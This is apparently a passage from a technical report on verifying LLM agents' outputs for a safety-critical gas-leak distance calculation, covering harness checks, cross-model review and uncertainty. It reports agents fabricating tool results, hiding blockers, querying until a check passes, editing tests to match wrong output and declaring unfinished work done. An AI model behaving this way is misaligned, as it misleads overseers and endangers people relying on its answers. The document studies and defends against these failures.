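The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from reasoning before they acted, wrong answers rose from 17.3 to 25.6 per cent. But Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than non-reasoning models from the same families. The comparisons differ because Kaynar and colleagues changed the instructions to a given model, while Kraishan compared separately trained models. Neither result is a good reason to rely on reasoning as a safeguard.

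Sometimes the harness causes the fabrication. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, found that 13 agents reported results from tools they had never called in 0 to 42.5 per cent of runs, depending on the model. The harness let a model write a tool call and a final answer in the same text, then accepted the answer without running the tool. This explained 462 of the 469 runs in which the proprietary models made no tool call. Qwen2.5 14B called tools in 61 per cent of runs with this harness and 93.5 per cent with its built-in tool-call format. Most of these models are old, but any harness with the same flaw could produce the same result. A harness that inserts every number from a recorded solver run would block such answers.

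Newer models can still leave out what went wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on what the company calls "blocker deception". In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. At the ammonia site, the harness already detects that the wind reading is missing, so it should alert the crew directly.

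### Withholding a value that fails a check

The best evidence on how to handle a suspect value comes from *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026). They built SilentGuard, a harness that tests tool returns against invariants, which are relations that must hold whenever the tool works correctly. Their main tests used a catalogue that counts records.

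Suppose the catalogue holds 120 liver samples, of which 50 come from women, and an agent asks for that smaller number. The documentation gives the name of the filter for sex slightly wrong, so the catalogue ignores the filter and returns 120, with no error. SilentGuard then does the following:

1. It asks for two more counts, the liver samples that are not from women and all the liver samples. The samples from women and the others should add up to the total, as in 50 + 70 = 120. Because the catalogue ignores the filter again, all three counts are 120, and the sum is wrong.
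2. It sends the original call a second time and uses the new count if that one adds up.
3. If the second count is wrong too, it withholds the number. It tells the agent which value it couldn't verify and which other tool could redo the step.
4. It accepts only a count that has passed a check. If the agent keeps submitting others, the harness replies that the count cannot be determined.

The table shows the average results for seven open models. The brackets give the rates for the best and worst model.

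| What the harness does | Wrong answers when the tool is faulty | Correct answers when the tool works |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% (32–87%) | 84.9% |
| Warns the agent that the value failed a check | 70.1% (19–87%) | 86.3% |
| Warns it and allows it to decline | 18.2% (0–59%) | 83.5% |
| Withholds the value | 1.7% (0–4%) | 84.9% |

A warning alone had almost no effect on how often the agents answered wrongly, although many of them mentioned it and became less confident. Permission to decline greatly reduced wrong answers on average, but one model still answered wrongly 59 per cent of the time. Withholding the value worked for all seven models.

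Withholding the value also worked for three stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong in 89.4 per cent of faulty runs without protection, 11.3 per cent with a warning and none when the harness withheld the value. The warning had little effect on GPT-5.6 Terra, with 53.9 per cent of its answers still wrong, but withholding the value cut this to 0.2 per cent. A designer who tested only Sol could easily have concluded that a warning was nearly enough.

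Blocking results works only if the harness has evidence of the fault. When Dip and colleagues let a second model block results without seeing the extra counts, 70.8 per cent of answers were still wrong. With the counts, the share fell to 6.1 per cent.

The harness also has to hide the suspect number from the agent. Another version accepted only checked counts but left the failed count visible. The open models then answered wrongly 8.8 per cent of the time on average, and the worst model 24.8 per cent. Some agents kept sending new queries until an unrelated count passed the check. If the ammonia agent can still see the old reading of 4 m/s, it might also look for a way to use it.

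### What withholding costs and what it misses

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by giving no answer. When the tool was faulty, 95.8 per cent of runs ended without a number, and correct answers fell from 16.4 to 2.4 per cent. If a quarter of all calls were faulty, SilentGuard would answer 67 per cent of requests, and 3.3 per cent of those answers would be wrong. An unprotected agent would answer 90 per cent, with 24.6 per cent of its answers wrong.

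The ammonia site allows the agent to pass 1 request in 10 to the duty engineer. If withholding worked as it did for the catalogue, the agent would exceed this limit once faults affected more than about 10 per cent of requests. It could exceed the limit of 1 in 1,000 on distances that are too short at a lower fault rate, about 6 per cent, if every remaining wrong answer were too short. The sensors therefore still need maintenance even if the agent withholds answers.

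Declining to answer can also make a useless check look good, because an agent that answers fewer questions gives fewer wrong answers. Gurram tested a monitor that stopped suspicious runs and compared it with stopping the same number at random. With GPT-4o mini, the monitor stopped 186 runs on 475 tasks with known answers. In a separate run without the monitor, the model had answered 100 of those 186 tasks wrongly, fewer than the 130 or so expected from a random choice. Engineers should make the same comparison before they trust a new check.

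Checking invariants can't reveal a fault that leaves the values consistent with each other. Dip and colleagues wrote six new kinds of fault after finishing the design, and on these the harness only cut wrong answers from 61.1 to 24.5 per cent. In one of the faults, the catalogue matched word stems instead of whole words, which inflated the counts, but they still added up. The plume program that starts its search at 100 m likewise passes the test that doubles both the leak rate and the wind speed.

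Repairing a suspect value automatically is risky. Dip and colleagues also tried a version that recounted the records by another route. Across the six new kinds of fault, it produced 79 correct counts and 102 wrong ones, compared with 41 and 53 for SilentGuard. It marked 49 of the wrong counts as verified.

Many quantities have no exact invariant. A wind speed of 4 m/s, for example, doesn't have to match a known total, so the harness can only compare it with other sensors or a forecast. These comparisons sometimes reject a good reading. For these quantities, SilentGuard withholds a value only if the check's estimated false-alarm rate is at most 1 per cent. Otherwise it gives a warning.

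By this rule, the forecast comparison justifies withholding a value at a threshold of 3, where the false-alarm rate is 0.27 per cent, but not at a threshold of 2, where it is 4.6 per cent. Since warnings had so little effect, a check that is too unreliable to block a value shouldn't just warn the model. The harness can send the conflicting values to the duty engineer instead.

### Whether the error changes the decision

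A flawed solver can still give a useful answer. The plume program that starts its search at 100 m gives a dangerous answer in the afternoon, when the correct distance is 89 m, but the correct answer on the clear night, when the distance is 355 m. An agent that rejected the program in both cases would discard the correct answer for the night.

*SIRIS* tested whether models can make this distinction. Its simulator predicts how quickly groups of computers answer requests to language models, and 13 models had to choose the best of four designs for a given workload. *SIRIS* altered one calculation in the simulator and arranged the problems in pairs. In each pair, the altered simulator recommended the same design for two workloads, while the original simulator recommended that design for only one of them. A model that always followed the altered simulator's recommendation, or always rejected it,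 could therefore solve at most one problem in each pair.

About a quarter of the answers that correctly identified the flaw still chose the wrong design. GPT-6 Astra solved both problems in a pair in 79 of 87 attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol in 65, but every other model did so in fewer than half. Even Astra and Sol sometimes rejected a good recommendation because they had found a flaw that made no difference.

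Prompting the models to check more carefully had mixed results. When told to inspect the relevant code, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna found the flaw much more often but didn't consistently make better choices. Asking the models to review their choices helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which corrected 31 wrong choices and changed 10 right ones to wrong ones. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15 wrong.

The correct answers came from the original simulator, not from measurements, and the problems did not involve gas leaks. Still, the best result, about 91 per cent of pairs, is impressive for design research but far too low for a safety decision. Engineers should therefore decide in advance which known flaws matter under which conditions. Until someone repairs the faulty plume program, the harness could block any of its results below 100 m, including zero. The model can report a new flaw to the duty engineer,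 but it shouldn't be able to lift a block.

### A procedure for failed values

The experiments support a procedure in which the model makes none of the critical decisions:

1. Code checks the value before the model sees it.
2. If the value fails, the harness tries once more, preferably with a different source.
3. If that fails too, the harness withholds the value and everything calculated from it.
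4. The harness names the fault, both to the model and to the crew.
5. It gives the crew a cautious fallback that engineers agreed in advance, and passes the request to the duty engineer.

The second step needs a different source because a repeated call may return the same error, just as querying a frozen wind database again would return the same 4 m/s. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) altered the results of data-analysis tools but left the underlying tables intact. This lowered the success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points across three agent frameworks running a GPT model. When only one result was wrong, repeating the task often helped. When later results could be wrong too, agents sometimes checked an answer and still adopted the wrong one.

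### Applying the procedure to a failed wind sensor

Suppose the anemometer by the ammonia tank stops sending data at 15:10, and the database keeps returning its last reading, 4 m/s. At 23:00, under a clear sky, the crew reports a leak of 50 g/s. The age check rejects the reading because it is almost eight hours old. The harness then reads the second anemometer. If that reading is recent and passes the other checks, the harness can use it to calculate a distance and note that one sensor has failed.

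If both anemometers depend on the same failed feed, the harness has no valid wind speed and shouldn't run the plume program. Instead, it returns an error to the model explaining that the wind speed is unavailable because the last measurement is too old. The error shouldn't include the 4 m/s, and the harness should also remove the afternoon's result of 89 m from the conversation.

The crew still needs to know where to stand. Engineers can calculate fallback distances in advance from the least favourable conditions that the plume program accepts. The lowest wind speed that passes the site's range check is 0.5 m/s. Under the standard rules for stability classes, the least favourable class is D by day or under an overcast sky, and F on other nights. For a leak of 50 g/s, this gives:

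| What the crew can see | Assumed conditions | Fallback distance |
|---|---|---|
| An overcast sky at any hour, or any sky by day | Class D, 0.5 m/s | 270 m |
| A clear or partly cloudy sky, from an hour before sunset to an hour after sunrise | Class F, 0.5 m/s | 760 m |

The site would need a similar table for each size of leak, and a separate one for ammonia that escapes as a liquid. Even these distances aren't a worst case. The plume formula doesn't apply in almost still air, so the duty engineer has to ask the crew about the wind. The distances also exclude the site's separate margin for errors in the plume model.

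The fallback distance is two to three times as long as necessary in the two familiar cases, where the correct distances are 355 m at night and 89 m in the afternoon. This is well beyond the 50 per cent overestimate that the site tolerates for a calculated answer. An agent could therefore meet its safety target by sending everyone 760 m away, unless the site records each fallback as a request that the agent couldn't answer and counts it towards the limit of 1 in 10, as it should.

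A weather forecast can sometimes shorten the fallback distance. If the afternoon forecast is 4 m/s with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, subtracting three standard deviations leaves 1 m/s. For class D, that gives a distance of about 190 m instead of 270 m. If forecast errors are normally distributed, the real wind would be lower only about 1 time in 740, though large errors are usually more common than that. On the night in question, the forecast is 2 m/s. Subtracting 3 m/s gives a negative wind speed, so the distance stays at 760 m.

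The wind vane may have failed along with the anemometer, leaving no instrument to show which way the gas is moving, so the fallback should apply in every direction. The harness sends the crew a prepared message without involving the model: "No wind reading since 15:10. Stay at least 760 m from the leak in every direction. This is a precaution, not a calculated distance. The duty engineer has your request."

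Walking 760 m takes about nine minutes, and the duty engineer receives the request within two. If the crew can describe the wind from a windsock, the engineer may be able to shorten the distance before the crew has walked that far. The harness should go back to using calculated distances only after the anemometer has passed every check for, say, ten minutes, because a failing instrument may work intermittently.

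## Getting an independent check from another model, another method or a person

Some wrong distances pass every check on the inputs and on the report. Suppose an agent drafted the plume program in the office and took the coefficients from a table of plume half-widths, mistaking them for standard deviations. The half-widths are roughly a quarter larger. For class D, the table has 0.10 and 0.07 where the program needs 0.08 and 0.06, so the program spreads the gas too quickly and returns 73 m instead of 89 m. The inputs are correct, and the harness reports exactly what the solver computed. To find the mistake, someone has to calculate the distance another way, without misreading the same table.

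### How a shared error weakens a second check

Suppose the ammonia agent returns a dangerously short distance in 2 per cent of requests, and a second system that repeats the calculation does so equally often. If their errors are independent, meaning that a failure of one doesn't change the chance that the other fails, both will be wrong in 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 per cent, of requests. That is 1 in 2,500, which is within the site's limit of 1 in 1,000. The two systems would disagree on about 4 per cent of requests, and the harness could pass those to the duty engineer.

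Correlated errors make joint failures more common. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two systems with error rates p₁ and p₂:

P(both wrong) = p₁ p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation ρ is 0 for independent errors. When the two error rates are equal, it is 1 if the systems always fail together. With error rates of 2 per cent, the formula gives:

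| Correlation between the errors | Both systems wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% (1 in 2,500) |
| 0.03 | 0.10% (1 in 1,000) |
| 0.1 | 0.24% (1 in 420) |
| 0.3 | 0.63% (1 in 160) |
| 1 | 2% (1 in 50) |

A correlation of only 0.03 between the two systems' errors is enough to raise undetected errors to the most the site tolerates. At 0.3, the second system catches about two thirds of the first system's errors, instead of the 98 per cent it would catch if the errors were independent. These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because two wrong distances can differ from each other, and a comparison then still shows the error.

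The best-known test of independence comes from ordinary software. Some safety systems run two or more programs that different people wrote from the same specification, and compare the outputs. The Airbus A310 used two such programs for its slats and flaps. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write an anti-missile program from the same specification. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and was then run on one million random test cases. Even the worst program failed in fewer than 1 per cent of the million cases.

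Two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected if their failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed together. Redundancy still helped. According to the published counts, an average program failed about 700 times and an average pair failed together about 13 times, a 54-fold improvement. If failures had been independent, the improvement would have been about 1,900-fold.

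About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all appeared in programs from both universities, so similar teaching probably doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

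The programs were no more than about 1,000 lines long, and supporters of the method replied that a better development process can keep failures independent. That would be difficult to prove for a safety system. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent at the very low failure rates such systems need.

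### Asking another language model

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote gave no way to identify that model.

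Adding more models therefore helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine models. The number of independent votes they are worth is:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one item in the whole test.

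A model from another developer should be a better reviewer than a second copy of the same model, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between models from the same developer. They are also more correlated between more accurate models, so shared errors may become a bigger problem as models improve. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models judge answers to questions in areas such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in a different model family.

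Gorbett and colleagues found a much smaller benefit when two models judged the same fixed claims. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. In the ammonia example with 2 per cent error rates, the same drop in correlation would reduce joint failures from 0.75 to 0.55 per cent of requests, which is still several times the limit.

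The reviewer's ability matters too. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two reviews by the same model in new sessions found 42.7 per cent of the errors. One of those reviews plus one by a different model found 56.7 per cent. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better than the original model. The raw output of the same-model reviews is missing, which makes this comparison hard to verify.

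A reviewing model for the ammonia site should therefore be at least as capable as the agent and come from another developer. It should also be given the crew's own words, because a reviewer given only the tool call can't detect that the agent misinterpreted the request. Even then, Song's mixed pair missed 43 per cent of the errors.

### How agents check their own simulation code

The most detailed evidence on physics programs comes from the finite element study *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, November 2026). It tested 15 models on 17 tasks harder than those in FEM-Bench, such as simulating metals that deform permanently, bending plates and vibrating structures. Each model wrote each program five times without being able to run it. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 87.1 per cent of its programs correct.

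The models also wrote tests, which had to accept a correct program and reject faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate, at 82.6 per cent, while Claude Fable 5.1 reached only 49.9 per cent. A team that picks a model as its reviewer for its programming skill could easily end up with a poor reviewer.

Six of the models then worked as agents that could run and revise their code before submitting it. The agents submitted 249 incorrect programs, and the researchers examined how the agents had checked them. Many runs had more than one weakness.

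| Weakness in the agent's checks | Share of the 249 failed runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests covered too few cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a solver only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted mesh |
| The agent relied on general properties | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took the symmetry of a matrix, among other things, as confirmation that the solver was right |
| The tests shared an error with the code | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in the same way in both |
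| The agent adjusted the test to fit the result | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
| The agent changed the code after testing it | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna's last change produced negative values for a strain that can only accumulate |
| The tolerance was too loose | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so a result of zero would have passed |

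More testing by the same agent can fix the first weakness but is unlikely to fix shared errors. An agent that mistakes half-widths for standard deviations will probably use the same wrong coefficients to calculate the distances its test expects, so the test will compare 73 m with 73 m and pass despite the error.

The percentages cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often agents with the same weaknesses still produced correct programs. Language models sorted the runs. Three of them agreed completely on 104 of the 249, and a fourth decided the rest.

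### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Hamdi and colleagues use two measures of repeated attempts. Pass@3 is the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds, and Pass^3 is the probability that all three do. If c out of n attempts at a task succeeded, the estimates are:

Pass@3 = 1 − (n − c choose 3) / (n choose 3)

Pass^3 = (c choose 3) / (n choose 3)

Here "n choose 3" is the number of ways to pick three attempts out of n. If three of five attempts succeeded, Pass@3 is 100 per cent, because any three attempts include at least one success. Pass^3 is 10 per cent, because only one of the ten possible sets of three is all successes.

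Pass@3 is useful in an office, where an engineer can test several candidate programs and keep one that works. A crew near a leak acts on the first answer, so consistency matters more. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested an airline-booking agent that succeeded in 29.6 per cent of single attempts but succeeded in all five attempts on only 8.0 per cent of tasks.

Hamdi and colleagues also tried dividing the work between a coder and a tester:

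| Set-up | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, without running its code | 90.6% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, running and testing its own code | 96.5% | 77.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 as coder, GPT-6 Astra as tester | 91.8% | 84.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra as coder, Claude Fable 5.1 as tester | 97.6% | 88.8% |

The tester could run the coder's program but couldn't read its source code or the coder's conversation. It wrote its tests from the task description and reran them on every new version. Only the tester could approve the final submission.

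In one run, the coder's first program matched an exact solution almost perfectly, but the tester found that it failed under other loads and on other meshes. After the first correction, the tester shifted the whole boundary of the object by the same amount. Every point inside should have moved with it, but one didn't, and the coder traced this to a wrong derivative in the program. The third version passed all 27 tests and the independent evaluation.

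The models changed when the separate tester was added, so the rise in Pass^3 from 77.1 to 88.8 per cent doesn't measure the benefit of the tester alone. Claude Fable 5.1 on its own reached 79.4 per cent, even without running its code. The researchers call this part of the study exploratory. They did not test Fable or Astra as an agent that checks its own work, or two copies of the same model as coder and tester.

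The tester also approved six wrong programs out of 85 in the best set-up. All six came from two tasks that involve the same difficult type of plate element. As with Knight and Leveson's students, the program writer and the tester both seem to have failed on the hard part of the problem.

### Measuring the result before declaring it finished

A measurement by ordinary software can be a more independent check than another model's opinion. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) had four models write programs that build mechanical parts, such as a flange with a ring of bolt holes, with 156 attempts per set-up. They counted a silent failure when the agent declared the part done and it was a valid solid, but it failed at least one requirement.

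| Set-up | Silent failures | Correct parts among those declared done |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes the program once | 22 (14.1%) | 64% |
| It receives measurements, but may declare a new version done without them | 14 (9.0%) | 68% |
| It must see measurements of the final version first | 5 (3.2%) | 96% |
| A planner, a coder and a checker, all the same model, share the work | 4 (2.6%) | 96% |

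The second and third set-ups gave the agent the same kind of measurements but differed in when it could declare a part done. The fall from 14 to 5 silent failures could be due to chance (p = 0.056), but the rise in correct claims from 68 to 96 per cent is too large to be due to chance.

The separate checker also worked from measurements, but it declared only 57 per cent of attempts done, compared with 81 per cent for the single agent with enforced measurement, and it rejected 11 correct parts. The study used only 13 tasks, and one ambiguous specification caused 13 of the 31 silent failures in the first, third and fourth set-ups. With that task excluded, enforced measurement still reduced silent failures from 16 to 2 in 144 attempts.

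An agent may not act on a measurement it has seen. One agent noted that a hole was only half as long as required and still declared the part done. A harness that compared the measured length with the required one would have rejected the part.

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) compared checks in ordinary code with checks by a language model. The pilot had only 47 runs on five factual questions, all with one model of 8 billion parameters. None of the 20 runs without checks produced an answer. With coded checks and no planning step, eight of ten runs gave the right answer and the other two declined to answer. Across all versions, the code made eight of the nine corrections and the model made one.

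The versions with checks also stopped the agent from repeating the same action, which may explain much of the improvement. No version gave a confident wrong answer, so the pilot doesn't show whether the checks would catch silent errors. It does suggest running a reviewing model during development and turning each type of error it repeatedly finds into a coded check, as Afoud and Wu recommend.

### What each check can catch

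The table ranks five checks by the range of errors they can catch. The ratings are estimates based on the assumption that a reviewing model can read both the crew's request and the plume program.

| Check | The agent enters 5 g/s instead of 50 | Half-widths used as standard deviations | Search starts at 100 m | Plume formula used for a dense cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different solver | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Yes, if it models dense clouds |
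| A hand calculation | Yes | Yes, with coefficients from another source | Yes | No |
| A different model | Usually | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| The same model again | Usually | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Relations between runs | No | No | Yes, with the right relation | No |

A different solver is the only check on the list that can calculate how a dense cloud spreads. But two good gas models can easily differ by a factor of two in concentration, which in the plume example means 89 m or 128 m, so a result of 73 m might not stand out. A hand calculation with the same formula should agree to within a metre or so, so it is better at revealing small mistakes in the program. Running a different solver also takes longer than a crew can wait, so engineers have to do it in advance for typical cases.

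None of these checks can detect that a wind reading has stopped updating if the check uses the same reading. An independent calculation needs its own source for each important input, such as a second anemometer on a separate feed.

### Relations that must hold between runs

Checking relations between runs comes last in the table, but it is quick and requires no known correct answer. Engineers change an input and check that the output responds as it should. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) credits this method, called metamorphic testing, to T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu, who proposed it in 1998.

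One example is the doubled-input test from code verification, where doubling the leak rate must have the same effect as halving the wind speed, provided the stability class stays fixed. A program that derives the class from the wind speed could correctly return two different distances.

This relation would catch a program that ignores the wind, but it would miss one that swaps the leak rate and the wind speed, because the two changes would still have equal effects. A second relation, that a larger leak must never shorten the distance, would catch the swap.

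Engineers can detect the search that starts at 100 m by reducing the leak rate in small steps and looking for jumps in the distance the program returns. The faulty program returns just over 100 m for a leak of 63 g/s and zero for 62 g/s. The test doesn't reveal the fault at 50 g/s, because the program returns zero both before and after the reduction.

Neither relation catches the half-width mistake or a program that reads miles per hour as metres per second, because each error affects both runs equally. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, prove a similar limit for optimisation programs, where changing one quantity at a time can't reveal that it is wrong by a constant factor. Their relations raised no false alarms and caught 56.1 per cent of the core errors, with about 25 quick solver runs per program. A program can pass such tests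 and still be wrong, so the tests can't replace the distances worked out by hand.

The method can also test reviewing models. A model that agrees both that the distance is over 80 m and that it is under 80 m must be wrong about one of them. When Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge such pairs of claims, contradictions revealed 30 to 78 per cent of the false claims that two models had both accepted in their text answers. In the remaining cases, at least one model was consistently wrong, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one.

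### What a human reviewer needs

People and language models make different mistakes, but a supervisor who has already seen the agent's answer is no longer fully independent of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. This bias can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026).

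Wrong AI advice can mislead experts too. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their results overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases an expert who had been right alone changed to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. The AI's estimate influenced the final one nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did.

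The experts made half of their estimates under time pressure. The pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger and led the experts to rely more on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues note that other studies of time pressure have had mixed results. A supervisor at the ammonia site might rely on the agent even more than the pathologists did, because pathologists can inspect the image themselves but the supervisor can't see where the concentration falls to 160 ppm.

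*Trusting the Tool* reviews earlier research that gives some support to two remedies for over-reliance. People rely less on a wrong answer if they have to decide for themselves before seeing it. Explanations help when they make checking the answer easier than solving the problem alone, but otherwise they can increase over-reliance.

At the ammonia site, engineers could calculate distances without the agent's program and print them on a card. For a leak of 50 g/s under an overcast sky, the card would list 130 m at a wind speed of 2 m/s, 90 m at 4 m/s and 65 m at 8 m/s. The crew first withdraws to the fallback distance, which gives the supervisor time to think. The supervisor then reads the card, and the display shows the agent's result only afterwards. If the faulty program returns 73 m, the supervisor can immediately see that it conflicts with the card's 90 m, keep the longer distance and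 call the duty engineer.

The display should concentrate on facts that the supervisor can compare with something else:

| What the display shows | What the supervisor can compare it with |
|---|---|
| Wind 4 m/s, measured at 14:31 | The windsock and a watch |
| Overcast sky, open ground | The surroundings |
| Ammonia escaping as a gas, 50 g/s | The fitting, and whether liquid is spraying from it |
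| Stay-out distance 90 m | The printed card |
| Second anemometer out of service, so no comparison | The other readings, which now need more care |

Rejecting the distance should take no more effort than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. The supervisor could press a single button, without giving a reason, to keep the crew at the longer distance and alert the duty engineer.

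## Stating the uncertainty of the answer

The ammonia distance can pass every check so far and still be too short, because the leak rate, the wind speed and the plume formula are all inexact. The crew therefore needs a safety margin, which engineers can calculate with the methods in the *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (GUM), from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2023). The guide counts some computations as measurements.

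### Probabilities and separate cases

| Source of uncertainty | Example at the ammonia site | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and input error | The leak rate is uncertain by about 30%, the wind speed by about 20% | Probability |
| Numerical error | The plume program searches in steps of 0.1 m | Probability, but negligible here |
| Error in the model's form | Real concentrations differ from the formula's by a factor of two | Probability, if trials under similar conditions exist |
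| Choice of scenario | The sky is overcast or clear; the ammonia escapes as a gas or a liquid | Separate cases |
| The agent's own choices | The agent uses the city coefficients in some runs | A failure rate, measured by repeating the request |

Engineers can describe an error with a probability distribution if they can estimate how often errors of each size occur. The estimate can come from statistics on repeated readings (Type A in the GUM) or from other information, such as a data sheet or expert judgement (Type B).

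An instrument's data sheet rarely covers every source of uncertainty. The anemometer's random error is 0.3 m/s, or 7.5 per cent of a 4 m/s wind. But the wind at the leak can differ from the wind at the mast, and a one-minute reading only roughly predicts the next hour's average. The 20 per cent in the table allows for all three sources.

Averaging scenarios makes no sense, because a distance halfway between the gas case and the liquid case would be wrong for both.

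### Linear propagation

The simplest method in the GUM replaces the model with a straight-line approximation around the best estimates. For the plume formula, the approximation works best with logarithms, because errors in the leak rate and wind speed multiply the result. A standard deviation of 0.30 in the natural logarithm of the leak rate means the true rate is within a factor of 1.35 of the estimate about two times in three.

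1. Write down the best estimate and standard deviation of each input. Here, Q is 50 g/s with a log standard deviation of 0.30, and u is 4 m/s with 0.20.
2. Calculate the result from the best estimates, which gives 89.2 m.
3. Work out how strongly the result depends on each input. Near 89 m, σy σz grows as the distance to the power 1.94, so the distance varies as (Q/u)^(1/1.94).
4. Combine the contributions: √(0.30² + 0.20²) / 1.94 = 0.186.
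5. Calculate the bound. Only a distance that is too short is dangerous, so the site needs a one-sided 95 per cent bound, which is 1.645 standard deviations above the estimate: 89.2 × e^(1.645 × 0.186) = 121 m.

If the plume formula were exact, the true distance would exceed 121 m in 1 case out of 20.

This calculation treats the two standard deviations as known. If engineers had estimated the 0.30 from only five measured leaks, the GUM's correction for small samples would raise the multiplier from 1.645 to 1.86 and the bound to 126 m.

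It also assumes that the two errors are independent. JCGM warns that ignoring a dependency without good reason can lead to wrong decisions. Suppose the site estimates the leak rate by fitting the plume formula to gas readings, as the methane system does. A wind reading that is 10 per cent too high then makes the leak rate 10 per cent too high, and the errors cancel in Q/u. If the 0.30 already includes the wind error, the correct bound is only 108 m. Assuming independence would make the bound longer than necessary here, but too short in a formula that multiplied the two inputs.

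### Monte Carlo

The Monte Carlo method runs the model many times with random inputs. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), an edition of the GUM's Supplement 1 from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, sets out the steps. For the ammonia site they are:

1. Choose the number of trials. A million is often enough to get the length of a 95 per cent interval right to one or two significant digits.
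2. For each trial, draw a leak rate and a wind speed at random from their distributions.
3. Run the plume program on each pair.
4. Sort the distances from shortest to longest.
5. Take the 950,000th as the one-sided 95 per cent bound.

With enough trials, the Monte Carlo method gives a bound of 121.4 m, compared with 121.2 m from the linear method. OIML recommends checking the linear method against Monte Carlo when in doubt. The two results should agree to within half a unit in the last meaningful digit of the standard uncertainty. Here that uncertainty is about 17 m, so the tolerance is 0.5 m, and the 0.2 m difference is within it.

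A million runs of a simple formula take seconds, but a fluid dynamics program may take hours for one. For such programs, OIML suggests doing 50 or 100 runs and assuming a normal distribution, though the result is less reliable than one from many more runs.

Engineers should look at all the results, not just the bound. If they ran the faulty plume program that starts its search at 100 m, about 73 per cent of the trials would return zero and the rest more than 100 m. The 95 per cent bound would still be the correct 121 m, but the absence of results between zero and 100 m would make the fault obvious.

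### The plume model's own error

Both methods have so far assumed that the plume formula is exact. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, proposed a way to drop this assumption, which Kennedy and O'Hagan illustrated with data from a release of radioactive material at Tomsk. In simplified form:

measurement = m(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here m is the model, x the conditions, θ the model's adjustable parameters and ε the measurement error. The discrepancy δ is the error that remains even with the best parameter values.

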